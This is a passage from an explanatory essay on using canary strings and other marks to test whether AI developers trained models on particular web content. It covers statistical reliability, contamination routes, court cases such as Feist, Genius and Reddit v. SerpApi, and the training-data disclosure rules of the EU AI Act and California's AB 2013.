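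A negative result also applies only to the marked pages, not to articles the site published before it started using canaries or to any other site. If a test needs 1,000 copies to work, a developer could have trained on 50 marked articles without being detected. The result may therefore be good evidence that the developer didn't train on a whole archive, but not that it didn't train on a few articles.

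### Positive controls

A negative result is more informative if the tester can show that the test would have detected a mark the model was trained on. Medical laboratories do this with positive controls, samples known to contain what the test is meant to detect. Here, a positive control is a comparable mark known to be in the model's training data. If the test finds the controls but not the site's canary, the developer probably didn't train on many marked pages. If it misses the controls too, the negative result is not evidence that the developer left those pages out.

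The hashes in BLOOM's training data became reliably detectable above about 90 occurrences, so they can serve as natural controls. If a site had put a string of similar length on 500 pages and tests found no sign of it in BLOOM, the developers probably hadn't used most of those pages. The comparison would be weaker if the site's string was in hidden code, because text extraction is more likely to remove hidden code than visible text, where the hashes appeared.

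For a closed model, a tester could look for similar hashes in sources that the developer admits using, such as Common Crawl. Some hashes appear often in error messages and program code. The tester wouldn't know how many copies of each hash remained after the developer cleaned the data, but could compare the site's canary with hashes that had about as many copies in the original crawl.

Planted controls would be better. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer could add canaries with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies, which would show roughly how many copies the test needs. The licensed text should go through the same extraction and filtering as scraped pages. The developer shouldn't know which pages contain the controls, or it could preserve those marks while removing everyone else's.

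Establishing high power also takes many controls. If a test detects all 20 of its controls, its power could still be as low as 86%, since a test with that power would detect all 20 about 5% of the time. At 86% power, if the odds that a developer used the data were even before the test, a clean result still leaves a 12% chance that it did. Lowering that chance to about 5% requires 95% power, and to show that with the same confidence, the test must detect all of 59 independent controls.

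## What does a positive result leave open?

Positive controls matter less when a test finds the site's canary. Suppose a newspaper registered its canary in advance, and the string ranks first among 10,000 candidates, for a p-value of 0.0001. This result is direct evidence that the model learned the string. The newspaper would also like to conclude that the article was in the training data, that the developer took it from the newspaper's site, and that taking it was unlawful, but the p-value doesn't directly support those conclusions.

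In their proof for the rank test, Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner's random draw had no influence on the training data or the model. A tiny p-value is a strong reason to reject that assumption, but it doesn't show how the influence got there. A model that learned the string from a copy of the article on another site would produce the same result, even if the developer never collected the newspaper's page. In defining what a test should rule out, Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a model should count as "not trained on the text" if its training data contains something very similar.

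### How often a positive result is right

Even the conclusion that the model learned the string can be wrong by chance. Suppose a researcher runs the previous section's test, which has 80% power and a 1% false positive rate, on 1,000 models. If 10% of them trained on the marked articles, the test detects 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of the positive results are right. If only 1% did, the test detects 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so only about 45% of the positive results are right.

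A stricter threshold makes a positive result much more reliable. If the false positive rate were 0.01% and the mark were strong enough to keep the power at 80%, about 99% of positive results would be right even if only 1% of the models had trained on the articles.

How to interpret a positive result also depends on other evidence. If the newspaper's server logs show the developer's crawler downloading thousands of marked pages, it was likely even before the test that the developer had trained on them. A researcher who tests every model on the market has no such reason to suspect any particular one.

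### The BIG-bench string

Several well-known models can recite a long hexadecimal string from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models published in 2022, and chance can't explain this. If a model trains on the questions in a test, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. The BIG-bench task files therefore contain one fixed, public string, which people writing about the benchmark were also asked to include, so that developers could find these documents and leave them out. Unlike a newspaper's canary, which has to stay secret, this one works only if every developer knows it.

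*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.5 reproduced the string, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 later. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can also reproduce it. The person who tested that model first used Meta's own chat site, which looked the string up on the web, so they repeated the test on a site that didn't seem to offer search.

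The developers' explanations differ. The same post reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by canary strings and uses other methods to keep benchmarks out. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini says Google removes text that contains benchmark questions, with or without the string, and considers this the stronger approach. Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters by canary strings, which makes the result for Opus 4.5 harder to explain. A filter that looks for the exact string might miss a copy containing a line break or typo, but nobody outside the company knows whether that happened.

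A model that recites the BIG-bench string didn't necessarily train on BIG-bench itself, though the post treats the recitations as a sign that developers trained on benchmarks. The model could have learned the string from later benchmarks, which built it into their own, longer canaries, or from blog posts about testing AI that included it. If Google's filter works as described, Gemini could have trained on many discussions of BIG-bench and none of its questions. A model could also train on the questions without seeing the string, because someone who copies them to another site may leave the string out.

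To show that a model trained on the benchmark, the creators would have needed a second, secret canary that appeared only in the task files. They could also check whether the model can recite the questions. Zhang and colleagues accept long word-for-word recitation as sound evidence of training, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. But like a canary, recitation doesn't show which copy of the text the model learned from.

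### Innocent routes

In late 2010, Google suspected Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of copying its results. Google made up about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", and placed an unrelated page at the top of its own results for each. About 20 of its engineers then typed the queries into Google using Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar installed, and clicked on the planted pages. Within weeks, Bing showed the planted page for seven to nine of the queries.

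Google called this copying. Microsoft replied that its software records what consenting users search for and click on, and that Bing uses those clicks as one of about a thousand signals. Neither company disputed that the planted results had reached Bing. But the results got there through the engineers' own browsers, so Microsoft hadn't needed to visit Google's site.

A canary can reach a language model by similar detours:

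| How the string reached the model | Was the article in the developer's training data? | Did the developer take it from the newspaper's site? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's crawler collected the page | Yes | Yes |
| The developer downloaded a public archive, such as Common Crawl | Yes | No, the archive did |
| Another site reposted the page | Yes, as a copy | No |
| A data supplier licensed the article and passed it on | Yes | No |
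| A user pasted the string into a chatbot | Not necessarily | No |
| The developer built on another company's model | Not necessarily | No |
| The developer trained on another model's answers | Not necessarily | No |

A positive result may not be evidence of wrongdoing, because the developer may have licensed the content. Reddit, for example, licenses its content to Google and OpenAI for use in their AI tools, so a mark from Reddit in one of their models may be there with Reddit's permission. The same would be true of a mark found in a product that another company builds on that model.

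Training on another model's answers is more likely to pass on an invented fact than a random string. A model trained on text about Heritage Pie, the invented dish from the chat-only experiments, may mention its ingredients in answers that another developer then collects. A random string is unlikely to spread this way because a model would rarely produce it unless someone asked for it.

A stricter statistical threshold doesn't rule out any of these routes. Suppose 100 of the researcher's 1,000 models trained on articles their developers took from the newspaper's site, and 45 of the other 900 trained on enough reposted pages to learn the canary just as well. With 80% power and a 1% false positive rate, the test flags 80 models that used the site, 36 that used reposts and about 9 that used neither. Only 64% of the positive results identify a developer that took the articles from the site. Lowering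 the false positive rate to 0.01% removes nearly all the chance errors but raises that share only to 69%.

### A separate canary for each source

An owner can narrow down how its text reached the model by planting a different canary in each place it publishes. The newspaper might draw one string for its website, another for the feed it licenses to AI developers, a third for the articles it sells to other papers and a fourth for its email newsletter. Suppose the website's string ranks first among 10,000 candidates, while the others rank 4,100th, 7,700th and 2,300th. The model then probably learned from the website or a copy of it. If only the string in the articles sold to other papers stands out, the developer may never have collected text from the newspaper's own site.

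A website can also give each crawler a different string, because Common Crawl's crawler and those of the large developers usually identify themselves. A crawler disguised as an ordinary reader would receive the string shown to readers, so finding that string in a model would suggest that somebody had collected the pages with a disguised crawler.

Changing the strings over time helps show when a developer collected a site's pages. If the developer's licence ended on 30 June and the site introduced a new string on 1 July, a positive test for the new string means the model was trained on a page the licence didn't cover. This is useful when a developer admits using a site but says it stopped.

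But using more strings means fewer copies of each. A newspaper that publishes 4,000 articles a year and changes its string every quarter has about 1,000 copies of each string, which may be too few for a large model to learn. The newspaper also has to correct for running several tests.

If a developer collects the same article from the website and the licensed feed, deduplication may also remove the website's copy, so the absence of the website's string doesn't show that the developer never collected from the website. A canary identifies the text's original source, but not everyone who handled the text afterwards. If a data broker scraped the website and sold the text to three developers, all three developers' models could learn the same string.

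### False claims by owners

An owner can exploit these routes on purpose. Suppose the publisher of a subscription newsletter draws a random string, registers it properly and puts it in every issue. It then posts the string thousands of times on public forums that developers are free to use. When a new model learns the string, the publisher accuses its developer of bypassing the paywall. The accusation is false even though the draw was random, the timestamp is genuine and the p-value is correct.

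Prior commitment can't prevent this, because the publisher lied only about where the string had been. The accused developer could search for other copies on the web, in public archives and in its own training data, which may show the address each copy came from. An independent party could make the fraud harder by drawing the string and inserting it into the newsletter, so that the publisher never learns what it is. Even then, a subscriber with access to the page's code might find it.

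Once a canary becomes public, anyone can spread it, as people have innocently done with the BIG-bench string. A developer that discovers a secret canary could have someone post it widely before releasing a model, and later claim that the model learned it from the public copies.

An owner can also mislead by reporting only the canaries that gave positive results, which is why owners should register their tests in advance.

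### Forged training records

Developers can dispute a positive result with false evidence. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how the owner of an image classifier could produce a false proof that it trained the model without a picture it had in fact used.

Training adjusts a model's weights in many steps, each based on a small batch of examples. A developer can log the weights and the batch at every step, and an outside checker can repeat the steps to confirm that they lead to the same model. To forge the log, the developer takes each step whose batch contained the disputed picture, tries many batches without the picture, and records the one that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The checker accepts the substitution because it has to tolerate small differences.

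Kong and colleagues produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also made forging about a thousand times more efficient by reusing substitute batches for many images. A forged log shows only that the developer could have ended up with almost the same model without the image, not that it did train without it. Kong and colleagues argue that this is enough to raise reasonable doubt.

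But the method fails for outliers, which are pictures that differ greatly from the rest of the data, and there is a proof that this failure is unavoidable for simple linear models. No substitute batch will work if no other example would push the weights in the same direction.

A random canary should be an outlier of this sort. No ordinary text trains a model to predict vR8xJ4tG-603d, and the developer would have to replace every batch that contained one of the canary's thousands of copies. An ordinary news article is easier to replace, because training on other articles has much the same effect. This would be another advantage of canaries over tests on unmarked text, but Kong and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, so we don't know whether it holds for language models.

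### When proven copying isn't unlawful

Even if the newspaper can show that the developer took the article from its site, it may still lose in court. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, lost this way in the Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991). Rural had put invented entries in its directory to detect copying. Feist, which published a directory for a larger region, asked to license Rural's listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Feist hired people to check the listings, but 1,309 of the 46,878 white-pages listings in its 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four of the invented ones.

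The Supreme Court had "no doubt" that Feist had taken a substantial amount of information from Rural. But copyright infringement requires copying something original, and the court held that names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order are not original. Rural had put effort into compiling them, but under US copyright law effort does not make up for a lack of originality.

A newspaper is in a better position than Rural because its articles contain original writing. A site that publishes sports results or share prices could face Rural's problem, even if its canaries work well.

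The lyrics site Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics it published. In some of them, it arranged straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Genius found the pattern in the lyrics of more than 100 songs that Google displayed above its search results. Google said it licensed its lyrics from other companies, and one of them, LyricFind, said it might have unknowingly taken Genius's versions from another site.

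Genius sued Google and LyricFind in 2019 for breaching its terms of service and for unfair competition. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020 without deciding whether either company had copied from Genius. It held that the claims were in substance copyright claims, which only a copyright owner could bring. An appeals court agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

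Reddit has so far done better with a planted post, although its case concerns live search, not training. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York, accuses three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results by bypassing its defences against bots. It also accuses Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", of using such data.

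Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents. A few hours is far too short for a new training run, and Reddit itself describes Perplexity as an engine that feeds search results to another company's language model. Perplexity had told Reddit in 2024 that it didn't train any models on Reddit's content.

If Reddit is right about who could reach the post, its contents must have come from Google's results. But the post doesn't show which company collected them. According to Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), Perplexity replies that the only proper inference is that it received the post from one of the other defendants. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity also argues that merely buying scraped data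 doesn't make it liable. Reddit answers that a company that directs others to get past a barrier is still responsible, even if someone else "pushes the button".

The dispute concerns the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Another New York judge had ruled in December 2025 that crawling a site against its robots.txt file, a request for crawlers to stay away, does not violate that ban, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) explains. Google's defences go beyond a request by making visitors pass tests meant to tell people from programs.

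On 31 July 2026, the court largely refused to dismiss Reddit's case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court held that such defences can count as access controls even though any human visitor can read the results. It also held that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity itself bypassed them. But it dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, for much the same reason Genius lost.

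Google had sued SerpApi over the same defences, and a California judge dismissed its claims that July. Loeb & Loeb attribute the different outcomes to how the companies described their licences. Google had said little about the terms of its content licences, while Reddit had set out specific restrictions and a duty to protect its posts. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* recommends that businesses document who may use their data and who may protect it. Google amended its complaint in August to include its licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*).

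Reddit's case continues. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that a claim against Oxylabs has also survived in part, that Reddit has been unable to find AWMProxy, and that Perplexity has added a free speech defence. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the July ruling doesn't settle how the test post reached Perplexity.

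## Which statements about training data could a canary check?

Rural and Genius both lost in court, although their marks had turned up in another company's product, because copyright law gave them no claim. But if a developer says it never used a site, a canary can show that the statement is false, whether or not the copying was lawful. The EU and California now require developers to publish statements about their training data, and developers make further promises voluntarily. Many of these statements are too general for any canary to contradict.

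### What EU law requires

Article 53(1) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives providers of general-purpose models two duties concerning training data. Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for respecting "reservations of rights". EU law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners often reserve it in their robots.txt files. Point (d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

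Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a recent package of amendments postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems but didn't change these dates. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to gain the extra time. Some summaries were late. A provider should publish its summary by the time the model goes on the market, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began.

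The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. It doesn't check whether the provider used a particular work, because the Act's preamble rules out a "work-by-work assessment" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 108*). A canary shows only that a model learned from particular pages, so it is relevant to this duty only if it contradicts the summary.

### The template, entry by entry

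The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It begins with general information about the provider, the model, and the kinds and amounts of training data. A canary can't measure the amounts, which the provider gives in very wide ranges. The highest range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens.

A canary can test dates, though. The provider must give the latest date on which it collected data, and OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. If a site first published a string in September and the model had learned it, the date would be wrong. The tester would have to use the original release, because the summary also covers later releases, and providers normally have up to six months to update a summary after further training. OpenAI advertises a knowledge cutoff of 30 April, more than three months before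 the August date. A tester who plants a second invented fact to find out whether a chatbot is searching the web should therefore publish it after the August date.

The next part, on sources, requires a provider to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind used in training. If a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, only text datasets of more than 300 billion tokens have to be named. A canary in a dataset of 50 billion tokens could show that the developer used that dataset, but the summary could omit the dataset's name and still be correct.

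OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify which of the archive's many crawls it used. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), a review of 39 summaries, criticizes most providers for this omission, which prevents outsiders from looking up which pages were in the data. A site could narrow down which crawls were used by showing Common Crawl's crawler a new string every month.

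For licensed data, the template requires only a "yes" or "no" and the kinds of data involved. A canary in a licensed feed could contradict a "no". OpenAI ticked neither box but added a third, "Other", and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives and other unpublished content. Providers must name private datasets from other suppliers only if the datasets are publicly known, and OpenAI named none.

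Synthetic data requires a different test. OpenAI says it generated such data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". If Anthropic suspected a rival of training on Claude's answers, it could test the rival's model for traces of Claude's watermark. This would work only if the watermark is radioactive, meaning detectable in models trained on the watermarked text. Even if the test found traces, the rival might have collected Claude's text from ordinary web pages, and a summary that mentions unnamed third-party models would be accurate in either case.

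In most of the remaining entries, the provider describes its practices in its own words, such as how it removes illegal content. AIAL points out that many of these descriptions are noncommittal. Microsoft, for instance, writes that it "may use" a particular measure, which is true whether or not it used the measure.

### The largest 10% of domains

Providers must also list the top 10% of domain names their own crawlers visited, ranked by how much content the provider scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Suppose a large developer scraped 2 million domains and must list 200,000. A village newspaper ranked 900,000th might find its canary in the model, but it couldn't show that the summary was wrong, because the developer didn't have to list the newspaper.

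A large publisher has a better chance. If it planted different strings in several sections of its site and the model had learned them all, the developer probably took much of the site. The publisher could argue that a site that large must be in the top 10%, but it would need to know how much the developer had scraped from other sites. According to *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the template also doesn't make clear how to measure size, or whether to rank text, images and other kinds of data separately.

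The list also excludes anything the developer took from ready-made public datasets, including Common Crawl. A newspaper's whole archive could therefore be in the training data without the newspaper appearing anywhere in the summary. To show that it should have been listed, the newspaper would first need a canary that it had served only to the developer's own crawler.

Few developers have published a list of sources that a canary could contradict. As of August 2026, AIAL had found no provider that named the websites it crawled, and OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only broad categories. These gaps are visible without a canary. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) had criticized the template as too thin before providers began filling it in. Some small developers do much better. AIAL gives its highest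 grades to the French company Pleias, which publishes its training corpus, so a site owner can search it without a canary.

The European Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. Answering is voluntary, but an answer would be much easier to test than anything in the template. If a developer replied that it had never scraped the newspaper's site, a string shown only to that developer's crawler could provide direct evidence against the reply.

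### Opt-outs and paywalls

Providers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet the copyright duty. According to Crowell's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*, signatories promise not to circumvent effective technical protection, and to exclude websites that courts or public authorities recognize as persistent, large-scale infringers. The copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also commits them to using crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission has been consulting on which other machine-readable opt-outs developers should respect.

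OpenAI, which has signed the Code, describes its crawler in its summary as "designed to respect" robots.txt and "not designed to circumvent" paywalls. A single canary from a blocked page wouldn't refute a claim about design, since software can malfunction. Canaries from hundreds of blocked sites would be harder to explain as a malfunction.

PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* explains that blocking Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, signals that the site's future material should stay out of training. A publisher can test a promise to respect such a block by changing the canary string on its pages the same day it blocks the crawler. Finding the new string in a model would suggest a breach, unless the developer got the page from someone else, while finding only the old string would be consistent with the promise.

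That exception matters because the Code's commitment covers only crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them. According to Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act*, ordinary copyright law still applies to material that third parties scrape. OpenAI goes further than the Code, saying it also takes steps to apply opt-outs for its crawler, GPTBot, to public datasets where the signals are available. A site could test that claim by blocking GPTBot, letting in Common Crawl's crawler, and showing that crawler a separate string.

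Server logs are often better evidence than a model's output that a crawler fetched a blocked page. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its crawlers use, so a site can check whether the real GPTBot fetched the page, even if the page never went into a training set. Canaries are more useful against crawlers that hide their identity.

### California's high-level summaries

California's AB 2013 has required a similar disclosure since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets for generative AI systems that they have offered to Californians since January 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 required topics:

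- the sources or owners of the datasets, their purpose, their approximate size and the types of data in them
- whether they contain copyrighted or otherwise protected material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, the collection period, the dates of first use, and the use of synthetic data

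A canary could refute a claim that all the training data was in the public domain, because one copyrighted article in the data would disprove it, but it can't contradict an admission that the data includes copyrighted material.

The published disclosures leave little else to test, because almost any page that might carry a canary fits into one of the broad groups they list. OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together and lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The disclosure from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also lists only broad groups, including public internet data.

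Comparing a developer's statements with each other can be more revealing. In its California statement, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it says collection of its crawled data began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else crawled, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes AB 2013 for requiring precise details on minor points, such as when a dataset was first used, but nothing about whether the training data contains benchmark questions. Public canary strings like the one in BIG-bench are partly meant to reveal such contamination, but the law doesn't require developers to make a statement about it that a test could check.

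### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to have AB 2013 declared unconstitutional. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's claim that the law gives competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models.

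California replies that the summaries give consumers facts they can use to choose between products. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta calling this "classic commercial speech", which US governments can regulate more freely. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that he concluded the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives the public information about whether to use a model or rely on its output.

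The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it temporarily. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could undermine other disclosure laws.

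California defends AB 2013 partly by pointing out how little detail it demands. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers also argue that xAI has yet to name any trade secret that a summary would expose. A law that required a list of websites would let outsiders check much more with canaries, but a developer could argue more convincingly that the list was a trade secret.

### Bills that ask about individual works

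Two US bills would help copyright owners find out whether particular works were used in training. California's AB 412, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used and to respond when owners ask about their own works. Groups representing actors and artists support it because owners can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that small developers couldn't identify the owner of everything they collect from the web, so the bill would favour the largest companies. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that July, and Bauer-Kahan held it over until 2026.

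The federal TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand training records. Senator Peter Welch introduced it in 2024 and again, with bipartisan support, in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. An owner who declared a good-faith belief that a developer had used their work could get a subpoena from a court clerk. If the developer ignored it, courts would presume that the developer had copied the work. Music industry groups and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. Critics worry that owners would demand records on mere suspicion and expose trade secrets.

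A positive canary result would be a good reason for the belief that the TRAIN Act would require, and it could contradict a developer's answer of "no" under AB 412.

### Voluntary promises and consumer law

Some promises are more specific than anything in the official summaries. For example, Anthropic says that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt, doesn't open password-protected pages and doesn't bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A publisher could test the promise about passwords by putting a canary string only on pages behind a login. If a model later reproduced the string, a public archive would be an unlikely source, because archives shouldn't have those pages. But a subscriber might have copied them to another site.

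Promises not to train on customers' data are also specific, but harder to check. One account rarely supplies enough text for a model to learn a random string, but a company with thousands of employees could put the same string in every document they send to a chatbot. That might work if the provider trained its model to predict the documents' text, but probably not if it used them only in reinforcement learning. The nonsense signatures from the *Behavioral Canaries* experiments are meant for reinforcement learning, but an auditor would need to supply a noticeable share of the training data.

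A false promise can break consumer-protection law even if the copying was legal. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against deceptive business practices. After accusing the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos, it ordered the company in 2021 to delete the models it had built with those photos. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, but Popular AI cites a legislative analysis that identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it.

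Under such laws, a regulator has to show that a statement was misleading, regardless of who owns the copyright in the data, so a site like Genius could provide useful evidence. But the statement has to be definite enough for a canary to contradict. OpenAI's summary says the company "may use" people's ChatGPT conversations for training, subject to their settings and opt-outs. A canary could contradict that if it came from the conversations of a user who had opted out, but not if it came from an ordinary conversation.

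### Which test fits which statement

The last column assumes that the tester has no positive controls, which would make a negative result more informative.

| Statement | Suitable test | What a positive result would show | What a negative result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We used Common Crawl" | A string shown only to Common Crawl's crawler | Text from Common Crawl probably reached the model | Very little, since filters may have removed the page or the string |
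| "Our latest data is from August" | A string first published in September | The date is wrong, or the tester used a later release | Very little |
| "We did not scrape your site" | A string shown only to the developer's crawler, plus server logs | The denial is probably false | Weak support for the denial |
| A list of the top 10% of scraped domains | Different strings across an unlisted site, shown only to the developer's crawler | The developer used the site, but not that the site belongs on the list | Nothing about whether the list is complete |
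| "Our crawler follows robots.txt" | Server logs, and a new string planted when the block begins | In the logs, a direct breach; in the model, a breach or a copy from elsewhere | In the logs, no visit by a crawler that identified itself; in the model, very little |
| "We don't open password-protected pages" | A string that appears only behind a login | A breach, or a copy made by a subscriber | Very little |
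| "We don't train on customers' data" | Strings or nonsense signatures in business documents | The promise is probably false, if the false positive rate is low enough | Very little, unless the tester supplied a large share of the data |
| "We used only our own models for synthetic data" | A watermark test by another model's developer | The model learned from the other model's text, possibly through the web | Weak support for the claim |
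| "All our data is in the public domain" | A string in a copyrighted article | The claim is probably false | Very little about other works |
| "This summary covers our main sources" | None | A canary from an unlisted source would show use, but not importance | Nothing about sources that nobody marked |

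## How would a court or regulator use the result?

A canary result will rarely settle a dispute by itself, because the string could have entered the training data without any wrongdoing by the developer. It is more useful as a reason to inspect the developer's records, which can show where a page came from, when the developer collected it and under what licence. The court or regulator can then decide from those records.

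### A case without evidence of training

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright law applies, including to training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice in the case, called the training questions hypothetical and inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). One of his reasons was that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

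According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the publisher's example was a summary by the chatbot Gemini of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a special pool, gave its measurements and mentioned critics of the project, none of which was in the article. Such an answer is poor evidence of training, because Gemini can look up pages while it answers and can also make things up.

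A canary that Gemini had learned would have supplied some of the missing evidence, but it wouldn't have been enough for the training claim to succeed. The publisher relied on a special right that covers only online uses of press publications, and Szpunar doesn't count training as such a use. He also thinks that EU law generally permits training on protected works unless their owners have opted out. The judges have yet to rule. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright pending before them.

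Early evidence matters in Europe because most EU countries have nothing like the broad exchange of documents in US lawsuits. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a claimant can ask a court to order the other side to produce specific evidence. But the claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that is sufficient to support the claim. A registered canary could help a publisher meet that condition.

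### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can obtain records without a lawsuit. Article 91 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The required documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider obtained and selected it.

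If a provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the EU AI Office conduct its own evaluation of the model. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can then order the provider to comply or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and providers can also be fined for giving misleading information.

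When a model doesn't return log-probabilities to customers, the AI Office could use its evaluation powers to request them from the provider and run the canary test by the rules the publisher registered.

A single newspaper's result probably wouldn't be enough to prompt this, because the Office doesn't assess training data work by work. Results from many sites would be more relevant, since they could show that a developer's policy for respecting opt-outs doesn't work. Suppose 300 sites change their strings on the day they block a developer's crawler, and the developer's next model has learned the new strings from 40 of them. The Office could ask for the crawler's logs for those 40 sites and for any contracts under which someone else supplied the pages.

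Leads this specific would reduce the Office's workload. Christoph describes the Office as under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

It is less clear how a publisher should report a result. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for AI systems, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, but it names no channel for rights holders with complaints about a model. The publisher could write to the Office or complain to the developer, since companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to handle complaints from rights holders.

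According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that hadn't published a training-content summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't reply can expect a second request and then a fine. So far, the Office has pursued missing paperwork, which it can identify without testing a model.

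### Getting at the data in a US lawsuit

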